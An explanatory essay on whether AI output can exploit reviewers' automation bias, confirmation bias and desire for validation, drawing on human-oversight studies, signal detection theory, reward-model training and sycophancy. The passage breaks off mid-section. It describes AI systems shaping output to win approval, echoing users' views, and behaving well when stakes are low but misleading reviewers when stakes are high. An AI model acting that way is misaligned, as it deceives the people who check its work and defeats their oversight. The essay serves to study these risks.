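# Whether a manipulative AI can exploit confirmation bias and the desire for validation in the people who review its output

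## What a human reviewer does, and how wrong output gets approved

A human reviewer checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it, and must approve, correct or reject it. For example, an editor reads a machine translation before printing it, and a programmer reads generated code before running it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for effective human oversight where the stakes are high. However, the EU's data protection supervisor warned that putting a human into the process does not by itself produce better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

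Reviewers can approve wrong output because they are rushed or lack the relevant knowledge. They can also approve it because people tend to trust machines, favour what fits their existing beliefs, and like being affirmed. An AI system's output could exploit these tendencies, either because training favoured whatever people approve of or because the system selects output to get past a particular reviewer. How serious this is depends on how review works when there is no manipulation.

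### The clerk and the four outcomes

A clerk at a firm that compiles climate data might review emissions figures that an AI system has pulled from company reports, one from each. The clerk sees each figure next to the table it came from and decides whether it is right.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment almost exactly like this with 2,784 people from an online work platform. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong and how.

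Each decision has four possible outcomes. The clerk can correctly approve a right figure or correctly reject a wrong one. The clerk can also reject a right figure, which wastes time and may lead to a wrong figure replacing it, or approve a wrong figure, which sends the error out with a human signature on it. The false acceptance rate, which Beck and colleagues call "undercorrection", is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. Because the rate is calculated only from wrong outputs, a clerk who correctly approves thousands of right figures can still have a very high one.

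Suppose the system produces 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, and the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones. Then 20 errors pass, and the false acceptance rate is 40%. If the errors become harder to spot and the clerk catches only 40%, then 30 pass. The people who use the data now receive 50% more errors, even though the system makes no more mistakes than before.

How often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck and colleagues found that participants corrected 82% of figures with a garbled digit and about 77% of figures copied from a nearby table cell for the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they corrected only 31% and accepted the other 69%. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, and the task had one objectively right answer.

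### Poor discrimination and leniency

A clerk's catch rate can fall from 60% to 40% for two reasons. The clerk may have become worse at telling right figures from wrong ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but want more proof before rejecting a figure.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Picture each figure as arousing some amount of suspicion. Wrong figures arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever arouses more suspicion than some threshold. Discrimination, written $d'$, is how far apart the two groups lie. The threshold, or criterion, written $c$, is where the reviewer draws the line. If $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and $F$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, then, in the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives for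 people checking AI-assisted work,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher $c$ means a more lenient reviewer. The false acceptance rate is $1-H$.

Suppose the original clerk also rejects 5% of the right figures. Here is that clerk next to two others, both of whom let 30 errors through:

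| Clerk | Wrong figures approved (of 50) | Right figures rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 48 | 932 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| More lenient | 30 | 15 | 955 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Worse at discriminating | 30 | 121 | 849 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The lenient clerk has the highest overall accuracy. Because errors are rare, approving more figures adds more correct decisions than mistakes, and a clerk who approved all 1,000 without looking would get 950 right. Tracking only overall accuracy would therefore reward leniency. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that research on AI assistance generally has this problem, because equal performance can hide a change in how much evidence people demand before they decide.

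Both patterns appear in the emissions experiment. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, and this extra step made them more lenient, in that they approved more of both the right and the wrong figures. Overall accuracy did not fall even so. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The results on tables that depended on the reporting rules look more like poor discrimination. Participants approved most of the wrong figures there, and on one table whose figure was technically right, only 21% recognised it as right, a mistake that more suspicion would not have prevented.

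The way a system presents its work can also make reviewers more likely to reject it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, and attached longer and longer accounts of how carefully the recommender had supposedly checked. The models still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible one went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. People may well react differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a show of diligence always wins approval.

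Leniency is not always a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves their results when the system is more accurate than they are. How far they should lean depends on how often the system is right and how bad each kind of mistake is, so nobody can call a reviewer too lenient without some view of the harm errors do. If 950 figures are right and 50 are wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the clerk should reject a figure only when the signs of trouble are at least 19 times likelier in a wrong figure than in a right one. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless rejection, the clerk should reject a figure whenever the signs are even slightly likelier in a wrong one.

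### How a better system can hide a weaker review

If a better system makes only 20 errors per 1,000 figures, and the clerk, who now sees fewer mistakes, catches only 20% of them, 16 errors pass. That is fewer than the original 20, so a manager who counts the errors that get out will see an improvement. But the false acceptance rate has doubled, from 40% to 80%. If the clerk had still caught 60% of the errors, only 8 would have passed.

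Would a reviewer really slacken like that? There is a perfectly rational reason to do so, up to a point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that costs time. A sensible worker goes on checking until another minute is no longer worth it. If finding an error that is present takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, repairing it takes $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $D$ minutes later on, then under Lijo's assumptions the share of all outputs that are wrong and slip through settles at

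$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{D - R}$$

however many errors the system makes, so long as it makes enough of them to be worth checking. With Lijo's illustrative values (5, 10 and 600 minutes) that is about 0.85%, or 8 to 9 errors per 1,000. A better system makes the work faster and leaves it no cleaner.

If the clerk lets 8 or 9 errors through, the false acceptance rate is about 17% when there are 50 errors to find and about 42% when there are 20. The rate more than doubles even though this imaginary clerk has no bias and knows exactly how good the system is. So a rising false acceptance rate is not, on its own, evidence that anyone has been fooled. To show that trust or flattery raises the rate, a study has to compare reviews of output with the same number of errors and the same stakes.

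In the same model, misplaced trust lets more errors through. A clerk who believes the system errs half as often as it does stops checking sooner and lets twice as many errors through, about 17 per 1,000. The exact doubling depends on Lijo's assumption about how long errors take to find, but under any such assumption, a worker who expects fewer errors checks no more than before and lets through at least as many. This is theory, and the paper's only experiment tested an AI reviewer, so the paper explains why trust could matter but doesn't measure how much it matters in people.

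There is human evidence on rarity from a neighbouring field, visual search, which is the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much more evidence before they reported one (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since the smaller studies reported the most extreme effects. The shift was also larger where searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, which Caruso and colleagues point out is uncommon in real workplaces. The experiments compared rare targets with targets present about half the time. Going from 50 errors per 1,000 to 20 is a far smaller change, so the clerk's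 fall to a 20% catch rate is an illustration, not a forecast.

Adding more clerks does not automatically fix this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied students sorting images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and taking the majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate. Majority voting reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it reinforces a mistake that most of the voters share.

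### Why "approved" and "correct" are different targets

Developers train many AI systems, including most chatbots, on human judgements of their output, so a reviewer's leanings could get into the system itself. This is called preference training, and it trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the standard process. Developers first train the model on demonstrations of good answers. They then show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which from then on predicts human ratings in place of people. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

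The reward model usually rests on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a company's emissions figure. One answer correctly reports that the table doesn't contain it, and another gives a neat but wrong number. If people choose the neat number 70% of the time, its score under the formula is about 0.85 higher, and training pushes the model towards neat numbers. The calculation doesn't use the company's actual emissions. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a high reward means most people think the response is good.

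Most of the time that is a decent guide to whether it *is* good. Raters can often recognise a bad answer, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the method with large gains in truthfulness as well as helpfulness. The two targets come apart where the raters themselves judge wrongly. Had someone trained a reward model on the verdicts in the emissions experiment, it would have learned to expect approval for figures that break the reporting rules, because that is what most participants gave them. (The people who rate outputs during training are usually not the people who review them later at work. What matters is whether the two groups make the same mistakes.)

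### The argument in four premises

Three tendencies could produce such shared mistakes. Automation bias is trusting a machine's answer more than its reliability warrants and neglecting other evidence, as when the clerk skips the footnotes because software produced the figure. Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting and remembering evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, so a clerk who expects emissions to have fallen checks a figure less carefully if it shows a fall. The desire for validation is the wish to have one's opinions, work or competence affirmed, and it may make a clerk less critical of output that compliments the clerk's earlier estimate.

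The case that an AI system can exploit these tendencies to get wrong output approved then runs as follows:

1. Reviewers approve more wrong output when it comes from a machine they trust, fits their view or affirms them.
2. Training, or intent on the system's part, can shape output so that it makes use of this.
3. Output shaped in this way raises the false acceptance rate.
4. Review procedures do not cancel the effect.

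Psychologists can test the claim about reviewers without a manipulative AI, by varying what people believe about the source or what they thought beforehand. The claim about shaping concerns AI systems, and it would hold even if the shaping turned out to be harmless, as it might if training on approval also made outputs easier to check. The rise in the false acceptance rate therefore needs its own evidence, from comparisons that hold the number and importance of the errors fixed. The fourth premise is only that review procedures leave some of the effect in place. It would still be true if a safeguard halved the extra errors, though such a safeguard would be well worth having.

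## Automation bias: trusting an answer because a machine gave it

Some of the earliest evidence of automation bias, or trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants, comes from pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots in a simulator received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down one engine when the other was on fire. Cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, yet 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

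The 25% matters as much as the 75% because people make errors even without a machine to mislead them. A high error rate shows automation bias only when compared with a baseline. Several of the best-known experiments with AI systems lack the most useful baseline, which is how the same people judge the same cases without AI help.

### Errors of commission and omission

Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a pilot on autopilot may miss a drift in altitude shown on the altimeter because no alarm has sounded. A clerk who checks emissions figures can make either mistake, and both raise the false acceptance rate. Approving a wrong figure because the software produced it is an error of commission. If the software also marks doubtful figures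 for a closer look, accepting a wrong figure because the software didn't mark it is an error of omission.

Complacency, a related and older idea, means that people detect a system's malfunctions less often when they supervise it than when they do the work by hand. It differs from automation bias in that it describes how closely people watch rather than what they then decide. The two often occur together, since someone who has stopped watching has little reason to reject the system's output.

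Jovchevski and colleagues count approval of a wrong output as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, meaning that a person with the expertise the job requires could have recognised it with reasonable effort. A clerk who has four seconds to check each figure doesn't meet that condition. They also exclude people who go along with a machine to protect themselves, and cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of risk-assessment software but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Reviewers like these also let errors through, but teaching them to trust the machine less would not help.

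Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the reviewer follows the output without consulting the evidence against it. In the strong form, the reviewer has looked at that evidence and follows the output anyway. For example, a clerk who approves a figure without reading its footnote shows the weak form. A clerk who reads in the footnote that the figure covers only half the company, but still approves it, assuming the software is right, shows the strong form. Making the footnote more prominent might help the first clerk but would not help the second.

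Good evidence supports the weak form. In one experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. The strong form is harder to establish, because a reviewer who sides with the machine against contrary evidence may be right to do so.

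### When deferring makes sense

Suppose an AI model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a reviewer working alone gets 60% right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that the reviewer is no more likely to go wrong on the questions that the model gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 54 | 6 |
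| Reviewer wrong | 36 | 4 |

They disagree on 42 questions, and the model is right on 36 of those, or about 86%. More generally, if the model is right with probability $m$ and the reviewer with probability $h$, then

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h) + (1-m)h},$$

which is above one half whenever $m$ is larger than $h$. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the question should therefore side with the model every time, provided that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

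That policy gives 90 right answers instead of 60, but it also accepts all 10 of the model's errors, a false acceptance rate of 100%. A reviewer who always insisted on their own view would reject 6 of the 10 errors but also 36 right answers. That is better only if a missed error is more than six times as bad as a needless rejection.

A reviewer who always defers to the AI adds nothing, and some people conclude that the reviewer is unnecessary. Medical Economics describes a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats people and AI working together. That may well be true of average accuracy, but most reviewers are there to catch the remaining 10 errors, and a reviewer who always defers catches none of them.

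Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that people who follow a machine against their own judgement are often just reasonably unsure of themselves rather than biased. They reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual abilities warrant, however unsure the reviewer feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. The AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contains too few people with irregular incomes, but defers anyway because the system has generally been accurate.

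Suppose, hypothetically, that the system is right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on applicants like this one, and that the officer is right 60% of the time. The system is then right in only 40% of their disagreements about such applicants. The officer's mistake is to rely on the 90% average when the 50% figure applies.

This reply works because the officer knows about the gap in the data. It works less well for a reviewer who can't tell where the system is weak. Jovchevski and colleagues would identify excessive trust partly by whether reliance led to correct decisions, but in the example with 100 questions, one deferral in seven goes wrong even though the policy is sensible, so a single bad outcome can't show that the reviewer was biased. Bias matters less to whether wrong output gets approved, because a reviewer who defers for excellent reasons approves just as many errors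 as one who defers out of awe.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

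Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

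Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of the systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The study also compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, which presumably helped the radiologists. Part of the fall in accuracy is therefore due to losing that help, but it is hard to say how much without unaided readings of the same images.

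A smaller study that Sánchez describes does include unaided readings, and it concerns errors of omission. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not flagged them. That looks like the weak form of the bias, since people can't weigh evidence they have barely looked at. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and used a set of cases deliberately rich in errors.

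Wrong advice from a language model also misleads doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which is now well out of date. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

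Physicians with clean recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with clean advice and 76.1% with the faulty set. The 76.1% figure averages over three cases with planted errors and three without. If the errors did no harm on the three clean cases, physicians were right on only about 62% of the other three. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

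This trial also compared good advice with bad advice and had no group that worked without AI. A physician who ignored every faulty recommendation would still have lacked the help that the other group received. The trial cannot show whether the course was useful, because every participant had taken it, but it does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to close the gap.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians judge children's records, some with a diagnosis suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. But the published percentages imply that these figures come from four and six decisions respectively, too few to support a strong conclusion about how novices and experts differ.

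### Do experts override what they have seen?

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment with pathologists as a close match for strong automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each expert judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again at least two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers assessed whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain kind of DNA test.

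In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the line. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these and led an expert who had been right to a wrong answer in the other 38. The study's headline figure of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the expert was wrong to begin with or the AI was right. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

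There are two problems with treating these 38 cases as strong automation bias. First, Rosbach and colleagues left a two-week gap so that the experts would not remember the images, and an expert who can't recall an earlier estimate isn't knowingly overriding it. Second, people who judge a difficult image twice will sometimes give different answers even without AI. The study had no group that made both estimates unaided, so some of the 38 reversals, and some of the 29 helpful ones, could be ordinary inconsistency.

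The study has better evidence of a milder influence. The experts' final estimates lay roughly midway between their own earlier figure and the AI's, with a weight of 0.55 on their own and 0.44 on the AI's. Relying on the AI was reasonable, since it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Under a ten-second countdown, the weight on the AI's figure rose to 0.48. The harmful reversals were no more frequent under the countdown, but the estimates in them were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. The count of reversals excludes cases in which the AI repeated an expert's own mistake, which the group examined in separate work on confirmation bias.

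A game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe demonstrates the strong form more cleanly. Players decided whether to trust a partner. They first judged the partner from a record of past choices, and some then received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. Among players who had just judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when an AI advised cooperation. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had formed their own view minutes earlier, so forgetting can't explain the change.

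The machine label caused the effect in that game, but it doesn't always. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. So part of what researchers call automation bias is probably a general readiness to take advice when a question is hard. Reviewers may need protection from confident wrong advice from any source, and removing the word "AI" from the screen would not provide it.

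### First impressions, rewards and attitudes

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues varied three things that might affect how much reviewers trust a system. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The two groups treated the remaining seven figures about the same, so three answers were apparently too few to change how much people trusted the system. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. They did no better than the rest, though a larger prize with better odds might still work. Of the three things, only the extra effort of typing in a correction clearly mattered.

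Participants' existing views of AI mattered more. About a week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with favourable views approved more of the wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more of both the right and wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

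The study does not show that firms should hire sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. When most outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects freely will score well almost automatically. With 50 errors per 1,000 figures, as in the clerk's case, the same habit could easily lower overall accuracy while still reducing the false acceptance rate. Beck and colleagues also did not assign participants their attitudes to AI, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them better at reading tables.

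The experiment also had no one check the tables without an AI suggestion, which Beck and colleagues list among its limitations. So many of the people who approved figures that broke the reporting rules might have misread the rules on their own. The link with attitudes is the best evidence here that trust in the machine played a part.

### Good advice that reviewers ignore

People also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid or override an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person, especially after seeing it make a mistake. The pathologists behaved similarly. Rosbach and colleagues found them reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the suggestions were right, and concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias.

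Relying too little on a machine can also reduce accuracy. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model working alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done far better if they had copied its answers. The trial did not measure why they didn't. They may have asked the model the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

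Doctors ignored good advice there but followed bad advice in the Pakistani trial, possibly because the physicians in Pakistan received finished recommendations, whereas the others had to get something useful out of a chatbot themselves. Whatever the reason, a general claim that reviewers defer to machines is too simple, because the same person can reject a right answer and later accept a wrong one.

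The best evidence for humans and AI working together comes from a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden, which covered about 106,000 women. In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026 and Sánchez summarises, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and an earlier analysis of the trial found that the reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. The trial took place in real screening of patients and was far larger than any of the experiments with planted errors.

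The Swedish result does not necessarily refute the worry about silent AI systems, because a large gain on the cancers that an AI flags can hide a loss on the ones it misses. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI flags 85 out of 100 cancers, and that readers confirm 88% of those but find only 39% of the other 15, as in the eye-tracking study. They would detect about 81 cancers in all, close to the Swedish result, and women would be better off overall. But the readers would be worse at catching the AI's errors. They would find about 6 of the 15 unflagged cancers, compared with about 11 without the AI, at the 71% rate from the same study.

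Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy a model's answers less than doctors in experiments do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which physicians saw patients with or without a chatbot's help. The researchers used the physicians' clinical notes to try to distinguish the two groups and did little better than chance, which they took as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the model's assessments. This is reassuring, but a method that looks for broad differences between notes could miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a physician accepted.

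Another encouraging result comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, but the share that someone later reverted (undid) did not rise. That share might have risen if overwhelmed reviewers had been approving anything.

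However, reverts are a weak measure of missed errors, because someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix on top of it. Spectacular failures are reverted quickly, but a subtle error that looked right to the reviewer may look right to everyone else for years. And if a firm makes twice as many changes and the share reverted stays constant, the number of reverts doubles, so even its visible errors would have become more numerous.

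### Why a manipulative system could be different

In these experiments, the machine's errors occurred by chance or were planted by the researchers, and none of the systems was trying to get its output approved. This matters for the deference calculation because the 86% figure depends on the model's errors being independent of the reviewer's. If the reviewer misjudged 9 of the model's 10 errors instead of 4, only one would show up as a disagreement, and even a reviewer who never deferred would approve the other nine. This overlap can happen without anyone intending it, but a system that aimed at approval would have a reason to cause it.

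A track record is weaker evidence when the system might be manipulative. A clerk who trusts software because it has been right 90% of the time assumes that the next answer will resemble the earlier ones. That assumption is fair if the system's mistakes are accidents, but poor if the system behaves well when little is at stake and misleads the reviewer when a lot is. The reviewer's trust would then match the system's average reliability and still be badly wrong in high-stakes cases.

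Explanations can also increase trust in a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which participants trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make mistakes, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did. Sánchez likewise warns that a persuasive account of an AI's reasoning may raise people's confidence without helping them tell right output from wrong. An honest system's explanations can have this effect by accident. These studies don't measure how much stronger the effect would be if a system chose its explanations to influence the reviewer.

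Some evidence shows the opposite bias, called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a machine fail tend to distrust it more than its record deserves. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of theirs, so both had in effect built a crude hostile system. A real one that erred so often would probably get caught, and algorithm aversion would then help protect reviewers. But this protection depends on somebody discovering the errors, and a clerk who approves a wrong figure usually doesn't find out.

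## Confirmation bias: accepting output that fits what the reviewer already believes

Confirmation bias can make a clerk check an expected figure less carefully, whether it came from software or a colleague. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, uses the term to mean treating evidence selectively, usually without realizing it. A barrister who argues one side of a case doesn't show the bias, because the barrister knows the argument is one-sided. People can show it even when they have nothing at stake, such as when they solve number puzzles.

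### Biased search, interpretation and memory

The best-known of those puzzles is about biased search. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence. They proposed sequences of their own, and he told them whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "successive even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and become more confident. But the rule was any increasing numbers, so every sequence of that kind fitted. Only a sequence that broke the person's guess, such as 3-5-7, could show that it was too narrow. A clerk searches in much the same way, finding the software's number in the table and never checking whether another row fits the reporting rules better.

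Biased interpretation means reading the same evidence differently depending on what one expects. Nickerson describes a 1983 experiment in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off family rated her ability above her grade level, and the group that believed the family was poor rated it below. Memory can be biased too. When people recalled a theory they had favoured and the evidence they had seen about it, they tended to remember the two as agreeing better than they did, with some misremembering the evidence and others the theory.

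Several conditions make these tendencies stronger. People search more narrowly when they have only one explanation in mind. They are most easily biased in interpreting evidence when it is ambiguous, when they have a stake in the answer, or when they formed an opinion early. In one experiment, people tried to identify a picture as it came slowly into focus. Those who had guessed from the blurred version often stuck to their guess even when the picture was sharp enough for newcomers to recognise. People also remember reasons for the side they have taken more readily, although they can usually give reasons for the other side if asked. Nickerson also concludes that once people have taken a position, their main purpose becomes defending it.

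A reviewer can easily meet all of these conditions at once. Suppose a clerk submitted an estimate last month, sees the software's figure before seeing the table, and must apply vague reporting rules. If the software's figure agrees with the estimate, the clerk has a stake in approving it, an early opinion, and room to read the rules either way.

A common mistake behind confirmation bias is failing to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the belief were false. Nickerson gives the example of a mind reader who describes a customer's character in terms that fit almost everybody. The customer notices that the description fits but forgets that it would fit just as well if the mind reader had no special powers. The mind reader can exploit this mistake without knowing anything about the customer, which suggests that an AI system might not need to be very sophisticated to do the same.

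### Telling it apart from automation bias

Confirmation bias depends on what the answer is, whereas automation bias depends on its source. When a clerk who believes emissions fell reviews software output that shows a rise, automation bias pushes the clerk to approve the figure and confirmation bias pushes the clerk to reject it. When the output shows a fall, both biases push towards approval, and an observer can't tell which bias caused it.

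Researchers therefore need to find out what people think before they see the machine's answer. They can then vary whether that answer matches and, separately, whether it is right. For a yes-or-no question, this gives four situations:

| | AI's answer is right | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reviewer's own answer | Both are right, and approval is correct | Both are wrong, and approval is false confirmation |
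| Conflicts with the reviewer's own answer | The reviewer is wrong, and rejection wastes a correction | The reviewer is right, and approval suggests automation bias |

False confirmation is a wrong output that matches the reviewer's own wrong judgement and so strengthens it. If reviewers approve far more of the wrong answers that match their judgement than of those that don't, their own beliefs are influencing approval. If they approve both kinds about equally often, trust in the machine is the more likely explanation, and attributing the same answers to a human expert would test that directly.

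Some difference would appear even without bias, since people who believe an answer will approve it. To measure the harm done by the AI's agreement, researchers would have to compare reviewers whose mistake the AI repeats with reviewers who look at the case a second time without the AI. If 30% of reviewers would catch their mistake on a second look, but only 10% catch it after the AI agrees with them, the agreement lets through 20 more errors in every 100. If hardly anybody would have caught the mistake on a second look, the agreement makes reviewers more confident without letting more errors through.

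### When agreement is real evidence

A reviewer who becomes more confident because an AI system agrees with them isn't necessarily biased. Suppose the reviewer thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and a system that is right 80% of the time, regardless of what the reviewer thinks, also labels it true. Out of 100 claims that are each 60% likely to be true, 60 are true, and the system labels 48 of those true. It also labels 8 of the 40 false claims true. So 48 of the 56 claims it labels true are true, and the reviewer should be about 86% confident.

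Now suppose the system repeats the reviewer's opinion three times in four and makes an independent judgement, with the same 80% accuracy, the rest of the time. It endorses 57 of the 60 true claims, 45 by echoing and 12 on its own judgement. It also endorses 32 of the 40 false ones, 30 by echoing and 2 on its own judgement. Now only 57 of the 89 endorsed claims are true, so agreement justifies a confidence of about 64%. In general, if the reviewer starts at $p$, the system's independent judgements are right with probability $a$, and it echoes with probability $e$, then

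$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{system agrees}) = \frac{p\,[e + (1-e)a]}{p\,[e + (1-e)a] + (1-p)\,[e + (1-e)(1-a)]}.$$

When $e$ is 0 this gives the 86%, and when $e$ is 1 it gives back $p$, because a pure echo carries no information.

A reviewer who doesn't know about the echo will still be 86% confident. The reasoning is sound, and the overconfidence comes entirely from a false assumption about the system. If the reviewer approves claims at 80% confidence or more and investigates the rest, they will approve 8 false claims per 100 cases with the independent system and 32 with the echoing one. A reviewer who knew about the echo would be only 64% confident and would investigate.

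The echoing system disagrees only when it assesses the claim independently, so its disagreements are as informative as the independent system's. A disagreement from either should lower the reviewer's confidence in the claim from 60% to about 27%. But the echoing system disagrees in only 11 cases out of 100, compared with 44 for the independent system, so it gives the reviewer far fewer warnings.

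### How an echo misleads careful reasoners

Besides agreeing or disagreeing, real chatbots supply examples and facts, which they can choose to suit the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a tendency to endorse the user's position whatever its merit. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) ask how sycophancy would affect a person who follows the rules of probability perfectly.

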